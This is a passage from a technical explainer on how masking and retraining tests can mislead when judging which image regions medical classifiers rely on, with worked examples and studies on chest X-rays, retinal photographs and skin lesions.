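Replacing healthy tissue with more healthy tissue made almost no difference, as it should. The researchers altered only one group at a time, in this case the healthy images, so a fill that shifted those images' scores could change the ranking and therefore the AUC. If they had inpainted every image, a fill that shifted all the scores equally would have left the AUC unchanged.

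### Hiding an equal area elsewhere

Different fills show whether the replacement pixels matter, while control masks show how much the model reacts to being masked at all. In the chest X-ray study of vision-language models, these percentages of correct answers changed when the mask covered the disease, a matching position (usually the mirror image) or a far corner:

| Model | Marked disease hidden | Matching position hidden | Corner hidden |
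|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Hiding the disease changed 17.5 per cent of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers, and hiding the matching position changed 13.5 per cent, so only about 4 points are specific to the disease. The first figure alone would look like solid evidence that the model uses the diseased region. For Gemma-4-26B, about 20 points are specific to the disease.

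The finding was present in all of these X-rays, so every correct answer was "yes" and every change was to "no", the same direction as the skew in the brain scans. Without X-rays of healthy people, we can't tell whether the masks push these models towards "no" or just make their answers less stable.

The mirror-image position is a stricter control than the corner, but it can be too strict if the disease affects both sides, as fluid in the lungs (edema) usually does. For edema, hiding the mirror-image position changed between 33 and 58 per cent of the three vision-language models' correct answers, compared with 12 to 27 per cent for the corner. Some of the changes at the mirror-image position probably occurred because the mask covered signs of disease, and subtracting them would make the marked region look less important than it is.

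*CANDOR* (2026) also found a large control effect. Like Sourget and colleagues, it measured how similar a network's internal features are before and after masking. Across ten chest X-ray networks, hiding a box that contained signs of disease lowered the similarity by 0.090 on average, and hiding a box of the same size elsewhere lowered it by 0.062. About two-thirds of the drop would therefore have occurred without covering the disease, though a change in features doesn't always change the diagnosis.

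In the ultrasound study, *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, replacing the heart's main pumping chamber moved one model's estimates six times as far as replacing a control area, but a second model's only twice as far. Without the control, someone could have attributed the second model's entire shift to the chamber, when half of it came from replacing any area of that size. Replacing the control area shifted the estimates even though the fill consisted of real pixels from the same scan.

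A single control position can be unrepresentative, so several are better. If a researcher masks the region of interest and 19 other areas of the same size, and the effects differ only by chance, the region of interest will have the largest effect 5 per cent of the time. For the 4,765 photographs in the Leuven cup-size test, the 19 controls would take 90,535 extra model runs, or about a minute and a half at 1,000 images a second. A sliding-patch map needs no extra runs, because every position can serve as a control for the others. If masking lowers the score at nearly every position, the fill may be the cause.

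A black circle over the optic disc might look like a cup. It also changes the pixels much more than one over the darker retina around it, because the disc is usually the brightest part of the photograph. Even a model that doesn't use the disc might therefore react more strongly to masking it than to masking any of the 19 control positions. Filling each area with its own average colour would reduce that difference, but it could still leave a smooth disc-coloured patch that doesn't look like a real optic nerve.

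## When does test-time masking miss a region that does matter?

Test-time masking can also miss a region that the model uses. Sometimes the fill adds false evidence that makes up for the evidence it hides, and a different fill would reveal the region. In other cases, the rest of the image contains enough evidence to keep the score high. Even a perfect fill would then miss the region, because the problem comes from hiding one region at a time.

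### A fill that cancels the loss

Suppose a model converts this score to a probability of disease in the usual way:

s = 4L + 4E − 2

L is 1 if a lesion is visible, and E is 1 if the image contains an artificial edge, such as the border of a black patch. No training image has such an edge, so the model never learned to ignore it. With equal numbers of diseased and healthy people, masking has these effects:

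| Masked area | Probability, diseased | Probability, healthy | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Where the lesion is, or would be | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Elsewhere | 0.998 | 0.88 | 50% | 1.0 |

Masking the lesion lowers the diseased patient's score by 4 points, but the edge of the patch raises it by 4, so the score stays at 2 and the single-image map shows nothing there. The same mask raises the healthy person's score to 2, so the model can no longer distinguish the two. A test-set map based on AUC therefore marks only the lesion, while a map based on accuracy would mark every area equally.

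A control mask also reveals the problem. Hiding the lesion leaves s at 2, whereas hiding an equal area elsewhere raises it to 6, and the difference of 4 is the lesion's weight in the formula. The same subtraction on probabilities gives only 0.12, because a probability of 0.88 cannot rise by more than that. It is better to compare the scores before converting them to probabilities.

A black patch over a melanoma could have this effect if the model treats dark areas of skin as a sign of cancer. Inpainting avoids the black patch but can cause a miss that doesn't show up even in the AUC. If the mask leaves the rim of a lesion uncovered, the inpainting may fill the gap with more lesion. Diseased images would then keep their high scores and healthy ones their low scores.

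Test-time masking can also miss a region when the fill pushes predictions towards the label the model already gives. The black patches that Sridhar and colleagues put on brain scans skewed predictions towards "healthy". Suppose a model gives a scan a score of 2 for "healthy", which is a probability of 0.88, and one region contributes 2 points. Removing that region should lower the probability to 0.50, but if the fill adds 3 points, the probability rises to 0.95 and the region looks like slight evidence against "healthy". A doctor could see a map like this when trying to find out why a model had overlooked a tumour.

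Something similar may have happened to the image-only classifier in the chest X-ray study of vision-language models. Hiding the marked disease changed few of its "yes" answers, but the classifier also answered "yes" to most questions about random noise, so hiding the disease may not be enough to change its answer to "no". Masking X-rays of healthy people too would show whether the classifier can still distinguish masked healthy X-rays from masked diseased ones.

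### Two signs when one is enough

Now suppose that every diseased patient has two separate signs, A and B, that healthy people lack, and that the fill adds no false evidence:

s = 8A + 8B − 4

| Hidden | Score, diseased | Probability, diseased | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0.99999 | 1.0 |
| A only | 4 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| B only | 4 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| A and B | −4 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The single-image map gives each sign a value of 0.02, although together they account for almost the whole probability. The test-set map gives each sign a value of zero, because one sign is enough to separate the diseased from the healthy. Unlike in the example with the edge, using the AUC therefore doesn't reveal that the signs matter.

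A map of the score s would show a drop of 8 for each sign, because only the conversion to a probability hides the effect. Mapping the score doesn't work for every model, though. Another model might give a score of 4 if at least one sign is visible and −4 if neither is. Hiding one sign then changes neither the score nor the probability, and only hiding both reveals that the model uses them.

Duplicate evidence seems to be common in microscope slides. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, studied models that split a slide into thousands of patches and combine the patches' features into one prediction. On breast tissue slides from the BRACS collection, they searched for small sets of patches that could replace the whole slide, meaning that the predicted label stayed the same and its probability fell by no more than 0.05. With sets of eight patches, 73 per cent of the slides had at least two such sets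 with no patch in common, and half had at least three. Random sets of eight rarely met this standard.

Li and Su also removed the patches to which the models gave the most weight. Across their datasets, this lowered macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every label equally, by only 0.033 on average. The models accept any number of patches, so the researchers could leave some out without filling them in, and a fill can't explain the small drop. The models' design probably contributes to it, because the weights always add up to 1 and the remaining patches count for more when the top ones are gone.

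Repeated lesions can also lead a model to ignore some of them altogether. Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) argue in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs* that a network may disregard a weak sign during training if a stronger one carries the same information. A map that leaves the weaker lesions blank is then correct about the model, but it won't help a doctor find every lesion. The researchers therefore made their map without a classifier. They trained one network to alter brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease until a second network could not distinguish them from scans of people with milder impairment, and used the alterations as the map.

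A researcher can hide the stronger sign first to find out whether a model does not use the weaker sign or has a substitute for it. If also hiding the weaker sign then lowers the score, the model was using both.

### Small patches and missing objects

Test-time masking can miss a lesion that is larger than the patch, because the model may still recognise the lesion from the part left visible. Suppose a lesion fills four patches and the model can recognise it from any one of them. Hiding one patch at a time has no effect, but hiding all four with a patch twice as wide would show that the lesion matters. If the model instead needed to see the entire lesion, hiding any one of the four patches would change its output. The right patch size therefore depends on the model as well as on the lesion.

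Test-time masking can miss evidence that is spread across the whole image. Sourget and colleagues point out that their maps of single images might not detect the noise pattern of a particular scanner. Masking any one patch leaves most of that pattern visible, so testing for its effect requires changing the entire image, for example by filtering out the noise.

A model can also use the absence of something. In a public collection of skin photographs, many harmless lesions appear next to brightly coloured patches. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a model that had learned to treat the lack of such a patch as a sign of cancer. Masking bare skin with black or grey wouldn't reveal this, because the photograph would still have no coloured patch. The study tested for it by adding coloured patches to photographs of malignant lesions, and the model then misclassified many of them. A test-set map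 might also reveal it if the patches were always in the same place, because the mask would remove them from the harmless cases and make those look more like cancer to the model.

### Hiding several regions at once

Hiding A and B together lowers the probability by 0.98, far more than the 0.04 sum of their separate drops. A gap like that is a good sign of duplicate or saturated evidence, but it is hard to know which regions to pair. Testing all 461,280 pairs of the 961 patch positions takes almost eight minutes per photograph at 1,000 images a second, or about 25 days for the 4,765 photographs in the Leuven cup-size test. Hiding two regions at a time also misses any evidence that occurs three times, because one copy stays visible.

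Shapley values deal with duplicates by averaging each region's contribution over every order in which the regions could appear. A raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.98 in the half of the orders where it comes before B, and from 0.98 to 1.00 in the other half. Its average contribution is therefore 0.49, and so is B's.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single combination, the one in which everything else is visible. It adds that the estimate is unbiased if the hidden region is independent of the rest of the image. Independence doesn't seem to be enough, though. For the model that needs at least one of two signs, occlusion gives both a score of zero even if they occur independently, because hiding one leaves the other visible, and either is enough to produce the same output.

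An exact Shapley calculation for n regions needs 2ⁿ masked versions of each image. This is infeasible for 961 patches but practical for ten anatomical regions, which need 1,024 versions. For 4,765 photographs, that is 4.9 million model runs, about as many as an ordinary sliding-patch map needs.

For fine maps, random masks are an approximation that takes less computation. RISE, a widely used example, hides many regions at once in random patterns and credits each region with the scores of the images in which it was visible. Suppose each region is visible half of the time. For the model that needs one of two signs, the average probability is 0.98 when A is visible and 0.50 when it isn't, a difference of 0.48. With more duplicates the difference shrinks quickly, because at least one copy is nearly always visible. Four copies would get 0.12 each and ten copies only 0.002, compared with Shapley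 values of 0.24 and 0.10.

Random masks also produce false positives. When a lesion and some healthy tissue are both visible in a masked image, both get credit for the high score. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) calls this misattribution unavoidable with random sampling, although it diminishes as the number of masks grows. Hiding half of an image is also a larger distribution shift than hiding one patch, and Sridhar and colleagues report that missingness bias is strongly related to the share of the image that is hidden. A method that recovers duplicate evidence may therefore be more prone to distortion from the fill.

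Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, compared several of these methods on microscope slides of lymph nodes, in which pathologists had outlined the tumours. The AUC here is the chance that a map gives a random tumour patch a higher value than a random patch of nearby tissue:

| Method | What it hides | Time for one slide | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One block at a time | 0.6 seconds | 0.625 |
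| RISE | Random combinations | 10.7 hours | 0.608 |
| h-Shap | All combinations of four quarters, then of smaller quarters | 4.3 minutes | 0.922 |
| WaFR | One block at a time, dividing the influential ones, plus 127 random combinations | 6.3 seconds | 0.949 |

Occlusion did poorly at least partly because it was coarse, with only 50 model runs for an entire slide. RISE hid regions jointly and took nearly 11 hours but did no better, so joint masking is not enough if the masks are too coarse to separate a tumour from the tissue beside it. The comparison also can't measure how many of the missed tumour patches the model used, because a model doesn't have to use everything a pathologist outlines.

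WaFR, the team's own method, saves time by dividing only the blocks whose removal changes the score. In artificial images with up to 16 planted targets, it found at least 95 per cent of them when the model added up the targets' contributions. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss redundant evidence. If two copies of the same evidence lie in different blocks, hiding either block alone may change the score so little that WaFR never divides it.

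Another option is to show the model one region at a time. In the example, A alone and B alone each give a probability of 0.98, so both stand out. But a method that searches for the smallest region sufficient for the prediction can stop after finding one. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested such a method, Extremal Perturbation, on images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the model's exact output. The method tended to highlight only one patch.

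### What planted signals show

One way to test an importance map is to plant a signal in the images and check whether the map finds it. *When Explanations Lie*, a MICCAI tutorial for students of medical imaging, adds a bright square to the top left corner of children's chest X-rays with pneumonia and to the bottom right corner of normal ones. A small network trained on these images classified every marked test image correctly but only 67 per cent of unmarked ones. Always answering "pneumonia" would give about 62 per cent, so the network had learned little besides the squares.

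In the one X-ray the tutorial examines, occlusion placed nearly all the importance on the square. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's internal features, placed only 2 per cent there. Conditions were ideal for occlusion because the patch was the same size as the square and the image contained only one square. Planting the same square in two corners of each pneumonia image would be a harder test.

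Even this successful map could have missed a region that mattered. The network gave the marked X-ray a probability of being normal of about one in a trillion, which corresponds to a log-odds score of 27.6 for pneumonia. If part of the lung had contributed 10 of those points, hiding it would have lowered the probability of pneumonia by only about 0.00000002. That region would have looked blank because the tutorial's map uses probabilities. The poor result on unmarked X-rays makes a large contribution from the lungs unlikely, but the map alone doesn't rule it out. The tutorial also warns that an unchanged prediction in one image doesn't show that a model ignores a shortcut.

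Common tests of map quality can overlook missed regions too. One test, insertion, restores pixels to a blank image in order of importance and measures how fast the model's score rises. If one of two duplicate signs is enough to raise the score, a map that shows only that sign does well on this test. *AttributionLab* (2023) compared eight explanation methods on an artificial task with known answers. Occlusion ranked second on insertion but sixth on F1, which penalises both missed pixels and wrongly marked ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.02.

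### When hiding the lungs changes nothing

A chest X-ray model that stays accurate when the lungs are hidden may still use them. Suppose a model can detect a collapsed lung from either a sign in the lungs or a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Hiding the lungs lowers the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by only 0.02 when the drain is visible, but by 0.96 when the drain is already hidden. The first drop is small because the drain still provides enough evidence for the prediction.

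That other evidence may be a shortcut, or spurious correlation. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. A drain runs out through the chest wall, so a mask over the lungs can leave part of it in view. Age and sex may also remain visible in the bones and soft tissue. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) found that networks could identify sex with an AUC of 0.96 and age with one above 0.90. The networks also tended to base diagnoses on such attributes when these correlated with disease in the training data. A network trained to detect heart failure on X-rays skewed towards older patients had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.84 when the team used a training method designed to prevent the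 shortcut.

The disease may also be visible outside the lungs, as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Miao and colleagues got better results with looser lung masks in networks trained on masked images. This shows that the area around the lungs is informative, but not that a model trained on full X-rays uses it.

Third, the mask may still show the shape of the lungs. Air-filled lungs are already dark on an X-ray, so a model may treat lungs blacked out along their exact outline as unusually clear ones. The outline can also reveal the width of the heart, or that fluid has pushed up the lower edge of a lung.

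Different controls separate these explanations:

| Possible explanations | Control, with the lungs still hidden | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut or disease outside the lungs | Compare diseased and healthy people of the same age and sex, all without drains | A high AUC favours disease outside the lungs |
| Shortcut or lung outline | Use the same large rectangle for everyone | A high AUC favours a shortcut outside the rectangle |
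| Disease outside the lungs or lung outline | Use a larger outline from another patient | A low AUC favours the outline |

Matching patients works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of and recorded. An unknown shortcut, such as scanner noise, would remain after matching and look like disease outside the lungs. Repeating the test with the same masks at another hospital gives some protection.

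The borrowed outline has to cover the patient's own lungs completely, so it also hides some of the tissue around them. A fair comparison uses the patient's own outline, enlarged to cover the same area. If the AUC is lower with the borrowed outline than with the enlarged one, the model was probably using lung shape.

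## How can retraining on masked images mislead?

Retraining on masked images produces a new model that is used to the fill but may also use evidence that the original ignored, including evidence from the mask itself. Performance may therefore drop only slightly even if the original model relied heavily on the masked region. If the new model performs well with an organ masked, it may be using cues that have little to do with the disease.

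### When another sign takes over

Suppose half the patients have a disease and the images contain two signs of it. Sign A matches the diagnosis in 95 per cent of cases and sign B in 93 per cent, with independent errors. The original model uses only A, so it gives every patient the same answer when A is hidden.

| Hidden | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of a new model trained without the hidden signs |
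|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| A | 50% | 93% |
| B | 95% | 95% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% |

Masking A causes a drop of 45 percentage points at test time but only 2 after retraining, because the retrained model uses B instead, an effect called substitution. The original model uses only A, but someone who applied the 2-point drop to that model would conclude that it hardly uses A.

The 2-point drop in accuracy correctly measures A's unique information, because the most accurate way to combine the signs is to follow A whenever they disagree, which gives the same 95 per cent as A alone. The drop in AUC, however, is too small. Using both signs raises the AUC to 0.99, because cases where they agree are far more certain than cases where they don't. The best model without A has an AUC of 0.93, so A's unique information adds 0.06. The measured drop is only 0.02, because the original model ignored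 B and reached an AUC of 0.95 on full images, below the best possible 0.99.

The new model also differs from the old one by more than a slight loss of accuracy. A and B give different diagnoses for 11.3 per cent of patients.

### Leaving out a variable

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposes a version of the retraining drop for tables of data, called leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes it as

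LOCO importance of variable j = E[ℓ(μ₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ), Y) − ℓ(μ(X), Y)]

Here μ is the model that uses all variables X to predict Y, μ₋ⱼ is the model fitted without variable j, ℓ is the error on one case, and E is the average over cases. If ℓ is squared error, dividing the increase in average error from leaving out variable j by the variance of Y gives the drop in R².

Correlation reduces this kind of importance. Take an outcome that depends on two variables, each with a variance of 1:

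Y = bX₁ + cX₂ + noise

If r is the correlation between X₁ and X₂, then

rise in squared error after refitting without X₁ = b²(1 − r²)

rise in squared error after fixing X₁ at its average in the original model = b²

When the correlation is 0.9, the importance of X₁ measured by refitting is only 19 per cent of what it would be with no correlation. At 0.99, it is only 2 per cent. The second measure, which corresponds to test-time masking, does not change with the correlation because the original model still multiplies X₁ by b.

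Refitting a model without one variable can also change how it uses the others. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) considers procedures that first select a set of k variables. If one of them is unavailable, the procedure may also drop many of the other k − 1 when it selects again. A network retrained without the optic disc might similarly change how it uses the blood vessels, the nerve fibres and the colour of the retina.

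### Useless or duplicated?

If hiding a region doesn't lower accuracy after retraining, the region may contain nothing useful, or the rest of the image may contain the same information. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Hooker and colleagues knew that ROAR might not distinguish these two cases, but hadn't seen this happen in practice. Medical images may be more prone to the problem than the everyday photographs they used, because a disease often leaves several signs.

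In the Leuven glaucoma study, the AUC dropped from the 20 to the 30 per cent circle and then levelled off. Hemelings and colleagues conclude that the most unique information lies at or near the border of the disc, and that the whole area around the disc contains information about glaucoma.

The steady AUC is weaker evidence for the second conclusion. It could occur whether the ring between the 30 and 60 per cent circles contains many signs that also occur farther out or no signs at all. Training a network on the ring alone would distinguish these possibilities, but the team's inverted masks don't provide that test because they always left the centre of the disc visible.

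Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that removing pixels is a poor way to erase some kinds of information. In their simplest case, each of two classes has one image, and a new model can tell them apart as long as one remaining pixel differs enough, so accuracy falls only once every such pixel is gone. If the same images were described in other coordinates, the whole difference might lie in one number, and deleting that number would make them indistinguishable.

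Retraining can therefore miss a clue that is spread across the whole image, just as test-time masking can. If a hospital scans very ill patients on a machine that produces slightly brighter images, every region may have a retraining drop of zero, even if the original model relied only on brightness. The two-image case is extreme, though, because a model that must work for thousands of patients can rarely depend on one pixel.

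### Masks that give away the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that a retrained model can also learn from the mask. They use mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two labels are equally common, knowing the right one is worth 1 bit. For a masked image x′, a label C and a mask M,

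I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the total information about the label in the masked image, which limits how well a new model can do. The first term on the right is the feature information, which is what the image reveals about the label beyond the mask. The second is the mask information, which is what the mask alone reveals about the label. The third, a mitigating term, is what the mask would add for someone who had already seen the masked image. It is zero if the masked image shows exactly where the mask is, as a distinctive black patch would.

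Their example is a task in which a model has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good importance map marks the object, so the mask covers it. If both sides are equally common, the terms in bits are:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigating term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Undetectable inpainting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

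When a black patch covers the object, the new model can find the patch instead and classify every picture correctly. The retraining drop is then zero, so the object looks irrelevant to locating it. When undetectable inpainting replaces the object, the new model can only guess.

Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a network on the masks alone, without the original pixels. The masks came from explanations of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full photographs. Another small network could identify almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced with the average colour.

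The team then estimated each missing pixel from its eight neighbours and added a little noise, which made the masks harder to detect and the rankings of explanation methods more consistent. Methods can be ranked by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. In the tests with retraining, the correlation between these two rankings rose from −0.01 to 0.61. A large solid mask would be harder to disguise this way. For example, an optic disc filled in from its edges would become a smooth patch that a network could probably recognise.

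### Fixed circles and traced outlines

The CIFAR-10 masks could reveal so much because their shapes came from a classifier's explanations and varied with the category. If the mask is a circle of the same size and in the same place in every image, the mask information and the mitigating term are both zero, so everything the new model learns comes from the visible pixels.

Hemelings and colleagues used circles of fixed size because the size and shape of the optic disc could bias the diagnosis. The circles follow the position of the disc, but the photographs are already centred on it, so the position should reveal little. However, when a fixed circle is about as wide as an average disc, more of a large disc remains visible around it, and a network can still learn about disc size from the image. The team relied on its larger circles to guard against this. For a future study, it proposes scaling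 the circles to each patient's disc. This would make the disc's border easier to examine, but the width of the mask would then reveal the size of the disc.

Masks that trace an organ reveal its size and shape. If 70 per cent of glaucoma patients and 30 per cent of healthy people had large discs, and the groups were equally common, a network could be right 70 per cent of the time from the outline alone. In the Chákṣu photographs, enlarging the outlines in only the glaucoma images gave networks trained on the disc a perfect AUC. Sourget and colleagues note that doctors may also mistake large discs for glaucomatous ones and small discs for healthy ones, so the experts' labels could contain the same bias. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network relying on it could do worse for groups with few images in the training data.

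### Why solid masks cause larger drops

The 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* raises a different objection to ROAR. It uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that altering a map without using the model, for instance by blurring the map, can't add information about the model. If ROAR measured how well a map describes a model, blurring the map shouldn't improve the score.

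The paper gives a counterexample with two pixels. The first always equals the label and the second is random. One model's map marks the first pixel, and another model's map marks the second. Hiding the marked pixel and retraining gives 50 per cent accuracy for the first map and 100 per cent for the second. If both maps are changed to always mark the first pixel, accuracy is 50 per cent for both. ROAR scores this as an improvement, even though the maps no longer depend on the models.

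Real images showed the same pattern. The researchers tested two simple filters on maps from nine methods and baselines, across three image collections and three fractions of hidden pixels. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons. A filter that spreads each map's highest values to neighbouring pixels improved it in 74.

Blurring probably helps because it groups the hidden pixels together. The paper tested this with bird photographs and two kinds of random mask, neither of which used any information about a model:

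| Share of pixels hidden | Accuracy, scattered pixels hidden | Accuracy, one rectangle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Hiding half the photograph in one block therefore did far more damage than hiding half of it in scattered dots. This matters for medical studies too, even when they choose the regions in advance. A thin ring is easier to reconstruct from its surroundings than a solid circle of the same area, so performance may drop less after retraining with the ring masked, even if both regions contain equally useful tissue. In the study of geographic atrophy by Cluceru and colleagues, the narrow rim around the lesion still had the largest drop, so this effect doesn't explain why it ranked first. Comparing regions of similar shape and size would make such rankings easier to trust.

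### Skin photographs without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tried to remove the clues in the mask one by one. They trained networks to detect melanoma in magnified photographs of skin, using 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from a larger public archive. They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, then covered the silhouette with a black rectangle to hide whether the border was irregular. Finally, because melanomas tend to be larger than harmless lesions, they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels, about 70 per cent of the 299 × 299 image.

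New networks were trained and tested at each stage of masking. Performance fell when the lesion's interior was removed and fell again when its silhouette was removed. Even with the largest rectangular masks, however, the AUC stayed above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists on a published set of 100 complete images. Networks trained on entirely black images had an AUC of 0.5, as expected.

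The networks did much better than chance with the whole lesion hidden. This is more worrying than the comparison with dermatologists, because the dermatologists judged different images. The atlas images are also unusually easy to classify. A standard seven-point checklist had an AUC of 0.917 on them, which Bissoto and colleagues attribute partly to the atlas's selection of clear teaching examples.

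The masks may still have given away some information about lesion size. The team used a rectangle larger than 250 × 250 pixels when a lesion needed one, so an especially large mask could still suggest melanoma. The squares were also centred on the lesions, so they could reveal where the lesions were. Covering the same area in every image, and leaving out lesions that didn't fit within it, would have removed both clues.

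Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the networks used traces of how the photographs were taken, such as ink marks, rulers, gel bubbles and dark corners. The effect persisted when the networks were trained on the archive and tested on the atlas, so the two collections may share some of these traces. The researchers consider it unlikely that the remaining skin held medical information, because doctors using the checklists would find nothing to assess there. But networks can detect features that aren't on the checklists. For example, skin around a lesion can show age and sun damage, which are both linked to melanoma.

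For lesions that the atlas rates as hard to diagnose, hiding the lesion hardly changed the results. A map of how much performance drops after retraining would therefore mark the lesion as unimportant in the cases where doctors need the most help. In the archive, networks that saw only the lesion's diagnostic patterns, such as streaks and pigment networks, did worse than networks that saw only the skin around the lesion. The small number of images and the traces left by photography are more plausible explanations for this than that doctors should examine the skin instead of the lesion.

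### COVID-19 without the lungs

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020), Maguolo and Nanni found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They blacked out the centre of each image, which hid most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. The results were similar to those with full X-rays. They concluded that several common ways of testing COVID-19 detectors were unfair because the networks were learning features of the datasets that had nothing to do with the disease.

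Retraining on masked images can mislead when the X-rays of patients and healthy people come from different places. Suppose every COVID-19 image comes from one hospital and every other image from a second. Lettering at the edge, the position of the patient or the brightness of the background could then identify the hospital and therefore the label. A model retrained with the lungs masked would perform almost as well as before, even if the lungs were full of signs of pneumonia. This small retraining drop would correctly show that the lungs aren't needed to predict the labels in this dataset, but not whether they are useful for diagnosing COVID-19.

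Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, also tested COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays with the lungs removed. According to Sourget and colleagues' summary, the models could still distinguish healthy from unhealthy images, especially if they hadn't been pretrained on related tasks. Sourget and colleagues cite another study in which networks pretrained on everyday photographs were more affected by shortcuts than networks pretrained on medical images, although both performed about equally well. Starting weights may therefore influence which other features a model uses when an organ is hidden. If so, the drop in performance after retraining on masked images could vary with the starting weights, even though the images contain the same information.

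### Age as a substitute for disease

To judge how far the Leuven networks could have relied on age, one can convert the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma to an AUC. Suppose the ages of people with and without glaucoma follow bell curves of equal width. With glaucoma in 55 per cent of the images, the gap between the average ages, measured in standard deviations, is

d = 0.56 / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1 − 0.56²)) = 1.36

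and the AUC from ranking people by age alone is

AUC = Φ(1.36 / √2) = 0.83

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is higher than the 0.78 obtained from the five published age bands, because exact ages contain more information. The real ages don't follow perfect bell curves, so 0.83 is only approximate. A network would also have to estimate age from the photograph. If its estimates correlated at 0.9 with the true ages, the AUC would be about 0.80.

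With the 60 per cent circle in place, the networks had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88. Age could therefore account for much of their performance without the disc, though the calculation doesn't show that it did. The test on photographs from elsewhere doesn't rule out this explanation, because older people are more likely to have glaucoma in most populations. Calculating the AUC among people of nearly the same age would be a better check. If the networks were using only age, the AUC would fall to about 0.5.

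Age is a real risk factor, unlike a ruler mark or a hospital's lettering. But a doctor already knows the patient's age, and a network that estimates it from the retina hasn't detected damage to the nerve.

The comparison group is another possible source of clues. The people without glaucoma were patients at a specialist eye clinic who, the team says, could have had other diseases, including other disorders of the optic nerve. A network might do well partly by recognising those diseases.

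When a network succeeds with very little of the eye visible, it is hard to know what it used. One of the team's networks saw only a circle 1 per cent as wide as the photograph, about five pixels across after resizing, and still had an AUC of 0.67 for glaucoma. The same circle gave an R² of only 0.01 for the size of the cup, so the glaucoma network probably used something other than cup size. The colour of the dot might reflect pale tissue where nerve fibres have died, or the yellowing of the lens with age, which tints everything behind it, and the AUC doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

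### Negative importance

Retraining can even give a region negative importance. In the Chákṣu photographs, the retina around the disc had a retraining drop of −0.10.

Chance is one possible explanation, since these networks varied a good deal. On 18,000 photographs from another collection, the standard deviation of the AUC across five training runs was 0.048 for networks trained on full photographs and 0.031 for those trained on the disc alone. With so many test images, most of that variation must come from training. If the networks varied as much on the Chákṣu test images, then

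standard error of the difference = √((0.048² + 0.031²) / 5) = 0.026

A difference of 0.10 is almost four times as large as the training noise, so noise alone probably doesn't explain it. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the five runs shared much of their training data and the Chákṣu test set is small. If the true drop were only 0.01, the same noise would make the measured drop negative about 35 per cent of the time.

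The small dataset is a more likely cause, because a network may pick up accidental patterns in the surrounding retina that don't hold for new patients. Training on different fractions of the data would test this. If the drop moved towards zero or became positive as the number of photographs grew, a shortage of data would be the likely reason.

The mask may also have added information. Masking can't help an ideal model if the masked image depends only on the original pixels. But the experts who labelled the Chákṣu photographs also outlined the discs, and an outline could reflect their opinion of the eye. If so, an image of the disc alone contains information that the full photograph doesn't, and even an ideal model could do better with it. Repeating the experiment with a fixed circle around the disc would remove this advantage.

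Setting negative values to zero would make a map easier to read, but it would bias the importance values upward. If a region had no unique information and the standard error were 0.026, its importance would average about 0.01 instead of zero.

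## Can trustworthy maps be made without retraining for every region?

Retraining took 4,805 training runs for the 961-position map because every mask needed its own models. Other methods need less computation. To deal with the distortion from the fill, some train one model to cope with many masks, others change how a region is removed or filled, and one corrects the model's output afterwards. These methods can reduce false positives, but much of the evidence for them comes from everyday photographs, and some of them change what the map measures.

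For 4,765 test images and the speeds assumed earlier, the remedies need roughly the following on top of an ordinary test-time map:

| Remedy | Extra computing | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Random-mask training | 10 GPU-hours for five models | Training images and labels |
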